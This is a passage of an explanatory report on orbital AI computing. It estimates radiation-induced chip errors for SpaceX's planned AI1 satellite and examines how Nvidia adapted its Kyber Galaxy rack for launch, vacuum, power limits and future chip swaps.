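| 800 km | 1,000 to 2,000 rad | 5,000 to 10,000 rad |

The other rows use Forethought's annual figures, which give SpaceX a reason to keep its satellites low. Flying above about 1,400 km would avoid Earth's shadow and most of the need for batteries, but the chips would age many times faster.

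### Slow damage, wrong bits and dead parts

Radiation slowly damages a chip by leaving electric charge in its insulating layers. The charge shifts the voltage at which transistors switch and lets current leak through them, so the chip uses more power, makes more errors and eventually stops working. The newest processors have very thin insulators, which trap less charge. Power converters and flash storage handle higher voltages and need thicker insulators, so they may wear out before the GPUs do.

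A single particle can cause a bit error instantly. It leaves a trail of loose charge, and if the trail passes through a memory cell, the stored bit can flip. In processor logic, the charge can produce a brief false signal that the chip accepts as correct. If the particle hits a control circuit, the whole chip may hang until something resets it.

The harm from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, flipping the lowest bit of the number 0.5 changes it by less than 1 percent, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A number in Nvidia's 4-bit format can't change by that much, but a flipped bit in a scaling factor would change all 16 numbers that share it.

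The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. A wrong intermediate result affects one calculation, and the model may still produce the same next token (a word or part of a word). An error in the GPU's record of a conversation can affect the rest of that conversation. An error in the model's parameters affects every user until the operator reloads the parameters.

Destructive events are the rarest. In a latch-up, a particle switches on an unintended path between a chip's power supply and ground. Current surges through that path until a protective circuit cuts the power. If that takes too long, the chip burns out. Power transistors can also short-circuit if a particle strikes them while they are blocking a high voltage. Engineers reduce this risk by using transistors rated for much more voltage than they will face.

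| Part | Main weakness | Likely effect on a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Processor logic and on-chip memory | Wrong results with no warning | Silent corruption, such as a wrong token |
| Stacked memory beside the GPU | Errors too large to correct | The program stops |
| CPUs and their memory | Hangs and reboots | Work on that tray stops |
| Power converters | Burnout | One or more GPUs go dead |
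| Flash storage | Damaged files or a failed controller | A model or saved state won't load |

Small support parts can fail long before the processor does. *Design and Performance of a Universal SiPM Readout System* (2025) describes electronics for X-ray and gamma-ray detectors in orbit. The designers first chose a commercial power converter made for this type of sensor, but it failed a basic proton test and they replaced it. They then exposed the full design to a 58 MeV proton beam in Krakow, Poland, until it had received the equivalent of about 11 years in low Earth orbit, and its performance and power use didn't change. AI1's payload will have many power converters, because each GPU needs more than a thousand watts at roughly one volt.

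### Google's proton-beam test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a standard server with Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, and fired 67 MeV (million electronvolt) protons at the chip while it ran at full power. Protons at that energy can travel through about 18 mm of aluminum. The beam was 8 cm wide, so it covered the processor and the stacked memory around it. The main heatsink would have blocked a beam from above, so they aimed from below, through the circuit board.

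At its lowest intensity, about 2 rad a minute, the beam gave the chip five days' worth of orbital radiation every minute. At its highest, 1,000 rad a minute, it delivered more than six years' worth every minute.

During the test, the TPU ran programs that stressed the memory, programs that stressed the processor with little memory traffic, and a complete transformer, the type of AI model behind chatbots. The memory programs logged each error and continued. The others stopped at the first serious error, which let the team calculate the average dose between errors.

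Damage from accumulated radiation appeared first in the stacked memory, which began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose any one chip received. At 100 to 220 rad a year, AI1's chips would take 9 to 20 years to reach 2,000 rad. If Nvidia's chips are similar, accumulated radiation won't limit how long the GPUs last on a satellite designed to operate for about five years at 600 km. At 800 km, they could reach 2,000 rad within one to two years.

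Bit errors came much sooner. The transformer produced a wrong result without warning about once every 17 rad, and the memory reported an uncorrectable error about once every 44 rad. The team sometimes found wrong data when the memory had reported nothing, so they attributed most silent errors to the processor's logic and on-chip memory. They couldn't count the errors that the stacked memory had corrected, because the memory's software reports them only above a threshold that users can't change.

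At 150 rad a year and one silent error per 17 rad, each chip makes about nine silent errors a year. The team calculates that if a chip completes one request a second, about one request in three million goes wrong. The team considers that rate acceptable for running models but says the effect on training needs more study.

These rates give only a rough estimate of errors in orbit. The team counted errors per rad from protons of one starting energy, but a satellite is hit by protons of many energies. It is also hit by heavy nuclei, which the beam didn't contain and which are more likely to cause latch-up.

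### What is known about Nvidia's chips

Nvidia has more experience in orbit than Google but has published less about errors. Nvidia (2026) says its hardware has run AI in orbit since 2018, from its small Jetson computers to Hopper, the data center generation before Blackwell. Forethought reports that NASA exposed Nvidia GPUs to 6,000 rad without permanent failures.

In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite carrying an H100, a Hopper chip. According to *Space-CIM* (2026), it was the first H100 used in space, and its work included training nanoGPT, a small language model. The flight proved that a data center GPU can survive launch and do real work in orbit. It is weaker evidence about error rates, because at Google's measured rate a single chip would have a silent error about every six weeks, and a week-long job would have an 84 percent chance of finishing without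 one. Published accounts of the flight describe what the GPU ran but don't report how often it made errors.

In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience that "Thor is radiation approved", SAE Media Group's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* reported. Thor is a compact computer for robots and vehicles. It uses the Blackwell design but has ordinary low-power memory, so its approval is not evidence of how well the stacked memory that degraded first in Google's test withstands radiation.

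No beam or flight results for Blackwell's data center GPUs or for Rubin appear to be public. Nvidia lists "radiation tolerance" and "single-event upset recovery" among Kyber Galaxy's features, but its press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin NVL72 Space Computing Platform in Partnership With SpaceX*, includes no test data. Google's results are therefore the best available substitute, though they come from another company's chip. They also can't be safely extended to newer chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips became less sensitive to single particles for many generations, but that this trend doesn't hold beyond the 5-nanometer manufacturing generation.

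### From one chip to 72

Google's results allow a rough estimate for a payload with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs:

events per year = number of chips × dose per year ÷ dose per event

The table is based on Google's figure of 150 rad a year and on three assumptions: a Rubin GPU is as sensitive to radiation as a Trillium TPU, each Vera CPU and its memory are as sensitive as those in Google's test server, and every chip is always busy.

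| Event | Dose per event | Chips | Events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | 17 rad | 72 | 635 | 14 hours |
| Uncorrectable error in stacked memory | 44 rad | 72 | 245 | 36 hours |
| GPU crash | 5,000 rad | 72 | 2 | 5 to 6 months |
| Crash from a CPU | 450 rad | 36 | 12 | 1 month |
| Crash from CPU memory | 400 rad | 36 | 14 | 27 days |

Each chip would have a silent error about once every six weeks, so the whole payload would have one or two a day. Across the range of doses calculated for 600 km, the payload's errors would average 9 to 21 hours apart.

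The real rates could be higher because Rubin is a much larger chip. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of stacked memory, nine times as much as a Trillium's 32 GB. If uncorrectable errors rise in proportion with memory, the payload would have about 2,200 a year, or one every four hours. Better error correction could cancel some or all of that increase.

Forethought's estimate is far lower, at 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per GPU per year, or one to seven for the whole payload. Forethought also cites Google's measurement as one error per 10 million requests and calls that negligible. At one request a second, that rate would produce about three errors per chip per year, at least 30 times Forethought's own estimate. Forethought's estimate seems to count only cases in which two separate bits happen to flip in the same small block of memory. One particle can also upset several neighboring bits,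 or a circuit that controls many of them, and the beam test would have captured those errors too.

The errors wouldn't be evenly spaced. If three quarters of them happened in the South Atlantic Anomaly and AI1 spent 7 percent of its time there, both assumed figures, the payload would average one silent error for every 77 minutes spent inside the region and one every two days outside it. A solar storm that delivered a month's usual dose in one day would cause about 50 silent errors.

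Multiplying one chip's rate by 72 also leaves out failures in the switch chips, network adapters and shared power supplies that AI1's GPUs will depend on, none of which Google tested. If one model runs across all 72 GPUs, a crash in one stops the other 71. An operator could limit the effect of a crash by dividing the GPUs into nine groups of eight, each with its own copy of the model. Each group would have about 2.3 TB of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters in 4-bit form.

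A test of so few chips is also weak evidence about rare, destructive failures. The chip that survived 15,000 rad received the equivalent of 100 years in orbit, but AI1's 72 GPUs would accumulate 360 chip-years in five years. Zero failures in 100 chip-years is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 percent a year (with 95 percent confidence). At that rate, radiation would destroy about 11 of the 72 GPUs in five years. The actual number of losses may well be zero, but ruling out a failure rate that high would take proton tests on many more chips, as well as tests with heavy nuclei.

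### Shielding and error correction

Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter. Kyber Galaxy is about a third the size of a standard rack, so a box of this aluminum around it would have a surface area of roughly 4 m² and weigh about 110 kg, or about 5 percent of AI1's estimated mass. Cold plates, coolant and the satellite's structure also block radiation, so SpaceX may need to add less metal than that.

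Thicker shielding soon adds little protection. Ten millimeters stops protons of up to about 50 MeV and 20 mm stops those of up to about 70 MeV, but the inner belt contains protons of several hundred MeV. Forethought still considers shielding a bargain. It estimates that launching a 20 mm shell around the satellite's main body would cost $200,000, compared with about $9 million for the chips inside. At the assumed launch price of $500 per kilogram, that implies a 400 kg shell. The weight may be a bigger problem than the price, because the two-ton satellite already seems to have too little mass to spare for its solar arrays and radiators.

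Error-correcting memory fixes most flipped bits. The standard method adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5 percent more storage and lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect any two. Forethought expects hundreds of flips a day in the stacked memory of one H100-class GPU, so 72 GPUs would have tens of thousands a day. The hardware would correct nearly all of them unnoticed. Stronger codes can recover data even when an entire memory chip fails, but they add tens of percent of overhead.

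A second bit may flip before the system corrects the first. To prevent this, the system regularly reads through its memory and corrects single errors, a process called scrubbing. Scrubbing uses some memory bandwidth and power, but it can run more often over the South Atlantic and less often elsewhere.

### Catching the errors that memory checks miss

Error-correcting memory can't help when the processor calculates a wrong answer and stores it correctly. The simplest way to catch this is to run the calculation twice and compare the results, which halves the satellite's useful output. Running it three times and taking the majority answer also corrects the error, but leaves only a third of the output. Spacecraft computers often repeat calculations this way because their workloads are small, but a 120 kW payload would lose an enormous amount of computing capacity.

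A method that needs less computing checks the table multiplications that make up most of the work. The software sums each column of one table and adds the sums as an extra row. After the multiplication, the extra row of the result should equal the sum of the other rows. If it doesn't, the GPU repeats the multiplication. For a table with 4,096 rows, the extra row adds only 0.02 percent to the multiplication, although calculating and comparing the sums takes more time. Rounding hides very small errors from the check, but those are the least likely to affect the answer.

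*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends layering such defenses, with each suited to a different part of the system: error correction and scrubbing for memory, repetition for critical calculations, and software checks on whether final outputs make sense. The paper also proposes adjusting these protections during flight according to the satellite's position and the errors it has measured.

### Restarting and choosing the work

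When the hardware detects an error it can't repair, the affected program has to restart. The table's detected errors and crashes add up to about 273 a year. If each one stopped the entire payload for an assumed five minutes, AI1 would lose 23 hours a year, or 0.3 percent of its time. Even with nine times as many memory errors, it would lose only about 2 percent. Restarts are therefore a minor problem for a satellite that runs models for users, as long as they happen automatically.

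The computer that restarts the GPUs has to be more reliable than they are. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Starlink uses radiation-hardened versions of two commercial chips, a microcontroller and a programmable processor. A similar pair on AI1 could monitor the payload's current, cut the power within a fraction of a second of a latch-up and reboot a GPU that has stopped responding.

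Training needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state, because a crash otherwise destroys all the work since the run began. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a crash. A standard formula for the best interval between checkpoints is the square root of (2 × saving time × average time between failures). If saving takes one minute and the payload fails every 32 hours, the best interval is about an hour. Saving and repeated work would together take up about 3 percent of the computing time.

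Checkpoints don't protect against silent errors, because the system may save the corrupted state. GPUs combine their results during training, so one wrong number can spread to all of them. At the estimated rate, a month of fine-tuning on AI1 would include about 52 silent errors. The effects of most would probably fade as training continued, but a very large wrong number could ruin the run. Under the assumptions above, an operator could avoid three quarters of the errors by pausing training in the South Atlantic Anomaly, which would take up 7 percent of the time.

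Radiation errors do less harm when the satellite runs a finished model than when it trains one. The parameters don't change, so the satellite can reload a clean copy at any time, and an error usually affects only one conversation. Assuming the payload completes 100 answers a second, about one answer in five million would contain a silent error. Language models make ordinary mistakes far more often than that. The risk is greater when an AI agent acts on its own output, for instance by writing code or moving money, because a wrong digit may go unnoticed. An operator can run such work on the ground instead or check the results there.

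### SpaceX's position and its critics

SpaceX has said little about radiation and more about chip failures in general. In its stock market listing documents, the company says it plans "intensive pre-deployment testing" to reduce failures and doesn't expect to repair processors in space, according to R&D World's *Musk says the cheapest place to put AI is space*. Dwarkesh's *Notes on space GPUs* describes an interview in which Musk said a GPU that survives its early life is "quite reliable", so SpaceX can run the chips on the ground until the defective ones fail.

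That plan deals with manufacturing defects, not radiation. Dwarkesh places Musk's answer directly after a paragraph about radiation, but Musk was talking about servicing, which he says isn't an issue. Weeks of testing in a building will find a bad solder joint but won't show how a healthy chip responds to a proton, because few of those particles reach the ground.

SpaceX expects its later satellites to use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules out hardened chips for affordable AI computing in orbit because they cost more, run slower and are several manufacturing generations behind. That describes the present market, in which manufacturers make hardened chips in small numbers for governments and satellite builders. SpaceX could change the economics by making millions of them, but it would still have to give up some speed or chip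 area for the protection.

Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* makes the broadest radiation-based case against orbital computing, citing flipped bits, permanent damage to circuits and gradual deterioration. Google's test largely resolves the concern about gradual deterioration for a five-year satellite at 600 km, and restarts and error correction make most flipped bits tolerable. The published tests are too small to settle the objection about permanent damage. An IEEE Spectrum article also lists radiation among the major unresolved obstacles, according to Slashdot's *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit*.

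Some supporters of orbital data centers take radiation just as seriously. Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who sees advantages in orbital solar power, says in Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* that the hardware will need shielding or error-correcting software. Starcloud's Philip Johnston expects data centers in space to become cheaper than those on Earth within a few years. Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, a summary of an interview with him, describes radiation and heat as the two hardest problems and extensive testing in particle accelerators as essential. For AI1, that means testing Rubin GPUs, their switch chips and their power converters with both protons and heavy nuclei. Nvidia and SpaceX may already have done this, but they haven't published any results.

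## How Nvidia and SpaceX redesigned the rack for orbit

Kyber Galaxy has the same processors as the Vera Rubin rack that Nvidia sells to data centers, in a much smaller package. It has 18 compute blades, each with four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs, for 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total. Nine more blades hold the NVLink switches that let the GPUs work as one machine. The figure of 36 CPUs is Nvidia's own. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026) reported 32, as did CNBC, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026), but 32 CPUs wouldn't divide evenly among 18 blades.

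Because the processors are the same as those used on Earth, developers can use the same software in orbit, including CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. If a program fails on a satellite, engineers can try to reproduce the fault on a matching machine on the ground.

The design may still change. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* quotes a post from 24 August 2026 in which Musk wrote that SpaceX and Nvidia had designed the computer. But Nvidia wrote in a press release the same day that the two companies were still "working to adapt" the ground rack (NVIDIA, 2026). In December, Nvidia still described the computer's mass and volume as targets.

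| Change or claim | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit board instead of cables | Mass, volume, vibration | Design |
| A third of the ground rack's mass and volume | Limited room and lifting capacity | Target |
| Reworked mechanical parts | Launch forces | Design, no published tests |
| Low-outgassing materials | Vapors released in a vacuum | Design, no published tests |
| Liquid loops and unfolding radiators | No air to carry heat away | Design |
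| Radiation tolerance | Gradual damage and failed parts | Claimed, no published tests |
| Recovery from single-event upsets | Crashes and hung chips | Claimed, no published rates |
| 3.6 exaFLOPS per satellite | Demand for AI computing | Projected peak |

### A circuit board instead of cables

In the ground rack, a spine of copper cables connects the GPUs to the switches. The spine of Nvidia's Blackwell racks contains more than 5,000 cables. In Kyber Galaxy, the blades plug into a midplane, a rigid circuit board whose internal copper tracks make these connections. Nvidia calls the midplane "cableless" in its technical article.

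The board saves the weight of the cables and the space they need to bend. It should also survive launch better, because a board clamped along its edges moves as one piece. A rocket shakes its payload for several minutes, which can make a loose cable rub through its insulation or slip out of its connector.

However, very fast signals weaken more quickly in a circuit board than in a good cable, so the blades have to sit close together. The board also needs many layers to fit all the connections. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own 'Kessel' rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, citing SemiAnalysis, describes a SpaceX design with an 84-layer board, while a desktop computer's main board typically has fewer than a dozen layers. The factory has to align all 84 layers precisely, and one bad connection deep inside can ruin the whole board, whereas a technician can replace a bad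 cable.

Nvidia may already have had trouble with this technology on the ground. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that midplane problems had delayed a larger Nvidia rack to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. Kyber Galaxy connects half as many GPUs as that rack, which should make its midplane easier to build. But SpaceX wants Kyber Galaxy in orbit in late 2027, and a faulty midplane there could disable all 72 GPUs.

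### Kyber, Kessel and Space-1

The name Kyber Galaxy is confusing because Nvidia also has a ground rack called Kyber, which SemiAnalysis reported as delayed. The ground rack will hold 144 GPUs of a later type, Rubin Ultra. Kyber Galaxy uses ordinary Rubin GPUs, and Nvidia compares its size with that of the current 72-GPU rack, not the Kyber rack.

The two designs have a similar layout. According to Lockwood, a Kyber rack has two chassis, each with 18 computing drawers that hold four GPUs and two CPUs apiece. One chassis therefore has the same number of processors as Kyber Galaxy, which looks like half a Kyber rack with the earlier GPUs.

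Kessel is the code name SemiAnalysis gave for SpaceX's custom version of the Vera Rubin rack. It has 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and nine switch trays, and SpaceX intends to use it both on the ground and in orbit. Three weeks after SemiAnalysis's report, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, which has the same number of each and the same kind of board. The two are probably the same project, though neither company appears to have confirmed it.

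The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, which Nvidia announced in March 2026, is a separate and apparently much smaller product. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* reports that it offers up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100, Nvidia's data center GPU from 2022, and that it had no release date yet. An H100 performs about 2 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. Twenty-five times that is about 50 petaFLOPS, which a single Rubin GPU achieves with 4-bit numbers. The claim therefore seems to compare one Rubin GPU with one H100, with part of the gain coming from the use of 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers.

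At the March event, Huang also said that Nvidia and its partners were developing a new computer for orbital data centers. They still had to work out how to cool it, he said, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Announces Vera Rubin Space-1 Chip System For Orbital AI Data Centers*. That description fits Kyber Galaxy better than the module. Nvidia's December article mentions bringing the performance of the Vera Rubin NVL4, a four-GPU system, to orbit. A system that size would suit satellites far smaller than AI1.

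### Whether half a ton is plausible

Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center computing business, told journalists that Kyber Galaxy is about a third the size and weight of racks on Earth. Reuters put its weight at about half a metric ton, according to Voltgrid News. That would imply a ground rack of about 1,500 kg, the weight HPE lists for its GB300. The technology site KOCPC gives about 1,800 kg for the Vera Rubin rack, which would put Kyber Galaxy at 600 kg. Half a ton is therefore about right, but the true figure could be 100 kg higher, a difference of about 5 percent of AI1's estimated mass.

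Removing the cabinet and the power supplies isn't enough to reach half a ton. In a GB300 rack, the compute and switch trays alone weigh about 675 kg by Lenovo's figures. If the Vera Rubin trays weigh about the same, Nvidia also has to cut at least 175 kg from the trays, plus enough to offset the weight of the midplane. The metal cases are an obvious place to start, because a satellite doesn't need drawers that a technician can slide out. Engineers could also replace some of the copper with aluminum, which is less than a third as dense.

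Kyber Galaxy takes up a third of the ground rack's volume. That is about half a cubic meter, the size of a cube roughly 80 cm on each side. The smaller size also reduces the weight of the radiation shielding. A 10 mm aluminum shield would weigh about 240 kg around a full-size rack but about 110 kg around Kyber Galaxy.

GeekRadar points out that Nvidia's targets cover only the computer. SpaceX still has to supply the solar arrays, batteries and radiators, which don't shrink when the computer does.

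### Surviving launch and vacuum

Nvidia has reworked the computer's thermal, mechanical and electrical parts so that it can ride on a commercial rocket, according to EconoTimes. The cold plates are a particular concern because each presses liquid-filled metal against a large processor package with thousands of tiny solder connections, and repeated shaking can crack the solder or open a leak. Engineers usually check for this by shaking the hardware on a vibrating table harder than the rocket will. Nvidia hasn't published results from such a test.

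In a vacuum, plastics, glues and greases slowly release vapor, a process called outgassing. The vapor can condense on lenses and solar cells and block light, or darken a radiator's white coating. Nvidia says it chose low-outgassing materials. In the usual screening test, engineers heat a sample to 125°C in a vacuum for 24 hours. The material passes if it loses no more than 1 percent of its mass and no more than 0.1 percent condenses on a cooler plate nearby.

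If Kyber Galaxy contained 50 kg of plastics and glues that barely passed the outgassing test, up to 50 grams of vapor could condense on other parts of the satellite. Spread evenly over 220 m² of radiator surface, it would form a film 0.2 micrometers thick. It would do much more harm if it collected on the small lenses of the communication lasers, so SpaceX also has to control where the vapor escapes.

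"Upset recovery", one of the radiation features, presumably means that the system can restart a chip after a crash or a detected error, which would not help with silent errors. GeekRadar adds that customers need to know how often the work stops, not just that it can resume.

### Computing per watt compared with the GB300

Nvidia projects up to 3.6 exaFLOPS (3,600 petaFLOPS) per satellite in its 4-bit format, NVFP4. That is 50 petaFLOPS per GPU and 3.3 times the GB300 rack's 1,080 petaFLOPS. This peak rate assumes that every GPU calculates at full speed without waiting for data. Nvidia hasn't published a sustained result for a satellite.

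The ground Vera Rubin rack also uses much more power than a GB300. Nvidia's October datasheet, quoted by Voltgrid News, gives 227 kW at the rack's highest setting, compared with about 140 kW for a GB300 under full load.

| | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack | Gain per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at full load | 140 kW | 227 kW | – |
| Peak 4-bit rate for running models | 1,080 petaFLOPS | 3,600 petaFLOPS | 2.1 times |
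| Peak 4-bit rate for training | 1,080 petaFLOPS | 2,520 petaFLOPS | 1.4 times |
| Combined speed of GPU memory | 576 TB/s | 1,584 TB/s | 1.7 times |
| GPU memory | 20 TB | 20.7 TB | 0.6 times |

The Vera Rubin rack has two 4-bit rates because Nvidia rates each GPU at 50 petaFLOPS for running models and 35 for training. The higher rate relies on hardware that compresses numbers during the calculation, which helps some models more than others, so the training rate is the stricter comparison with the GB300.

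Nvidia advertises a far larger gain, saying the Vera Rubin rack produces about 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell rack, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*. Tokens are closer to what customers pay for than petaFLOPS are, and better software and faster links can raise token output by more than the gains in arithmetic and memory speed alone. But token output also depends on the model, the length of the input and how quickly each user needs an answer. No hardware rate in the table improves by much more than a factor of two per kilowatt, so a tenfold gain probably applies only to work that suits the new rack especially well.

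Even a gain of 1.4 to 2.1 times matters a great deal for AI1, because each additional kilowatt of computing needs more solar array and radiator. Doubling the work per kilowatt nearly halves the number of satellites SpaceX has to launch for the same output. But the memory is barely larger than the GB300's, so a single AI1 couldn't hold noticeably bigger models.

### Fitting the rack into AI1's power budget

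The datasheet lists power settings of 156, 187 and 227 kW for the ground rack. AI1's June ratings, which Musk has since raised, were below all three, at 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak.

The table lists the rack's settings and AI1's ratings in order. For the last column, the CPUs, switches and other parts are assumed to need 60 kW at every setting. This leaves about 2,300 watts for each GPU at the highest setting, which is the limit widely reported for Rubin.

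| Power | What the figure describes | Left for each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | AI1 average, June | 830 W |
| 150 kW | AI1 peak, June | 1,250 W |
| 156 kW | Ground rack, lowest setting | 1,330 W |
| 160 kW | AI1 average, July | 1,390 W |
| 175 kW | AI1 average, August | 1,600 W |
| 187 kW | Ground rack, middle setting | 1,760 W |
| 227 kW | Ground rack, highest setting | 2,320 W |
| 250 kW | AI1 peak, July | 2,320 W (the rack's maximum) |

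To run on the June average of 120 kW, the rack would need a power cap 23 percent below its lowest setting and 47 percent below its highest. Nearly all of the reduction would have to come from the GPUs, which would get 36 percent of their maximum power. If their speed fell in proportion, the payload's peak would drop to about 1,300 petaFLOPS. In the best case, where speed fell only with the cube root of power, it would drop to about 2,560. A GB300 rack on the same power would reach about 1,000, so Kyber Galaxy would still be the better choice, but its peak would be well below 3.6 exaFLOPS.

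AI1's July power ratings closely fit the Vera Rubin rack, which supports BASENOR's report that the increase lets the satellite carry one. The new average of 160 kW is just above the rack's lowest power setting, and the new peak of 250 kW is enough for its highest. By Musk's two-thirds rule, a rack that peaks at 227 kW would average 151 kW when running models, which is within the July average rating but well above the June one.

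Kyber Galaxy may use a little less power than the ground rack because it doesn't have to convert alternating current. If that conversion wastes 3 percent, the three settings would fall to 151, 181 and 220 kW. The lowest would still be slightly above AI1's June peak.

Raising the payload's rating also requires enlarging the rest of the satellite. The next table uses the ground rack's settings and assumes a 5 percent conversion loss and 5 kW for the spacecraft's own systems. The third column adds enough power to charge the batteries for a 21-minute eclipse on every orbit. The last column uses Musk's figure of 1,400 watts per square meter of radiator panel.

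| Payload runs at | Solar array, full sunlight | Solar array, longest eclipses | Radiator panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 kW | 169 kW | 221 kW | 111 m² |
| 187 kW | 202 kW | 264 kW | 134 m² |
| 227 kW | 244 kW | 319 kW | 162 m² |

The June design had a 150 kW array and up to 110 m² of radiators. The radiators would just about suit the lowest setting at Musk's figure, but only with coolant much hotter than Nvidia's ground racks accept. The array was too small for any of the rack's three settings. The arrays of more than 250 kW that Musk promised by October could run the rack at its lowest setting all year and at its highest in full sunlight.

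The radiators are therefore the tighter limit, because even at Musk's figure, 110 m² of panels can't shed the 175 kW average reported in August. SpaceX would need larger or hotter panels to run Kyber Galaxy at that level for long. The projected 3.6 exaFLOPS may be possible only in short bursts, with batteries supplying the extra power and the coolant absorbing the extra heat.

Nvidia could settle much of this by publishing Kyber Galaxy's power draw, which it left out of the December announcement along with the price.

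### Doubts about reliability and cost

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks the heat problem is solvable and worries more about chip failures. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary *Dylan Patel on space data centers* (2026), data centers return 10 to 15 percent of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs within two weeks of installing them, and the rate for Blackwell starts higher. At the Hopper rate, 7 to 11 of Kyber Galaxy's 72 GPUs would fail in their first two weeks, with no technician to replace them.

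Musk's plan to run the chips on the ground first should catch many of these early failures. But testing a GPU before installation can't reveal a connection that vibration shakes loose during launch. SpaceX would have to run the finished computer before and after a vibration test to find such faults. Patel also argues that larger chips fail more often, and Rubin is a large chip.

When Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, experts quoted by Reuters warned that data centers in space are still years away and that their economics are unclear. They also cited technical problems, including radiation, heat, debris and communication delays.

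Nvidia and SpaceX make different economic claims in response. In Nvidia's December press release, Musk predicts that space will be "the most economically compelling place to put compute", provided that SpaceX can make Starship fully reusable. Buck told journalists only that orbital data centers would add capacity to help meet demand on Earth. Buck's claim is much easier to meet, because customers who can't get enough power on the ground may pay extra for computing in orbit. Musk's prediction requires computing to become cheaper in orbit than on the ground, which Nishball and colleagues don't expect until around the end of the 2030s.

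## Fitting later chips and replacing old satellites

Press accounts describe AI1's compute payload as "interchangeable", which could mean either that SpaceX can fit a different company's computer to each new batch of satellites before launch or that a robot can replace a satellite's computer in orbit. SpaceX appears to have described only the pre-launch option.

### What SpaceX means by interchangeable

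SpaceX says its architecture supports compute modules "from any provider", which refers to the choice of supplier. Tom's Hardware also interprets this as a way to avoid depending on one chipmaker. TechSpot writes that SpaceX could start with Nvidia and later "swap in other silicon", and Kenney calls the satellites future-proof for a similar reason. Both descriptions make sense if SpaceX puts newer chips in newer satellites and leaves the old ones unchanged.

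SpaceX promises "continuous upgrades" of processors, but the promise appears in a passage about its planned chip factory. In its stock market documents, the company says it doesn't expect to repair processors in space. NVIDIA links the Vera Rubin computer to the "first-generation" Starmind satellite, which suggests that SpaceX will choose chips separately for each satellite generation.

In 2007, the US defense research agency DARPA used a robotic arm to move a battery and a computer from one orbiting spacecraft to another. Both spacecraft in that mission, Orbital Express, were built for the purpose. In 2020 and 2021, two Northrop Grumman vehicles docked with aging communications satellites and took over their steering, but replaced no parts. NASA canceled a more ambitious refueling mission in 2024, citing cost and technical trouble. Some government money now goes to removing satellites. SatNews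 (2026) reported in October that two Pentagon agencies had awarded contracts for deorbit vehicles to Firefly, D-Orbit, Katalyst and Starfish Space.

An AI1 computer would be much harder to replace than the one on Orbital Express. It weighs about half a ton, and a robot would have to disconnect its coolant pipes without spilling the liquid or letting in gas. Astronauts had trouble with a leaking ammonia connector on the space station in 2010, even though they could see what they were doing.

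### What the payload interface has to fix

Even before launch, SpaceX can swap one computer for another only if both fit the same interface, the agreed set of connections and limits between payload and satellite.

| Item | What the interface must fix | Published for AI1 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Voltage, current, size of sudden swings | Total power only |
| Cooling | Liquid, temperature, flow, pressure | Radiator area only |
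| Connectors | Power and data plugs, leak-tight couplings | Nothing found |
| Mass and balance | Maximum mass, position of its center | Kyber Galaxy's target mass |
| Vibration | Forces to survive, frequencies to avoid | Nothing found |
| Data | Speed and format of the links to the lasers | Route through Starlink |
| Software | Power limits, fault reports, restarts | Nothing found |

Voltage alone could rule out an otherwise suitable computer. A 120 kW payload draws 2,400 amperes at 50 volts, the level inside a GB300 rack, but only 150 amperes at 800 volts. Nvidia is moving to the higher voltage on the ground and describes 800-volt direct-current data centers for its Kyber racks. A satellite wired for one voltage would need a converter to supply the other. If the converter wasted 3 percent of the power, it would add 3.6 kW of heat.

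Coolant temperature matters just as much because it affects how much heat the radiators can shed. Under the assumptions used for AI1's radiators, its 110 m² of panels could shed about 83 kW with coolant averaging 50°C. A competing module that needed coolant at 40°C would cut that to about 70 kW, even if it were otherwise more efficient.

A heavier module can easily unbalance the satellite. Adding 100 kg to a module 2 m from the center of mass of a 2.1-ton satellite would move that center by about 9 cm. A thruster that had pushed through the old center would then turn the satellite slightly every time it fired.

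Nvidia's ground racks show that a common interface can work. According to Nvidia, racks built to its MGX standard share the same limits on power, cooling and dimensions, so a data center can mix different types without rebuilding the room. But Nvidia controls that standard. In its December press release, Nvidia promises a "reference architecture" that other space companies can also build on, so it wants its computer to fit many companies' satellites. SpaceX wants AI1 to accept computers from other suppliers too. If other chipmakers have to copy Nvidia's connections to get aboard, AI1 will be able to carry their hardware, but Nvidia's will be easiest to install.

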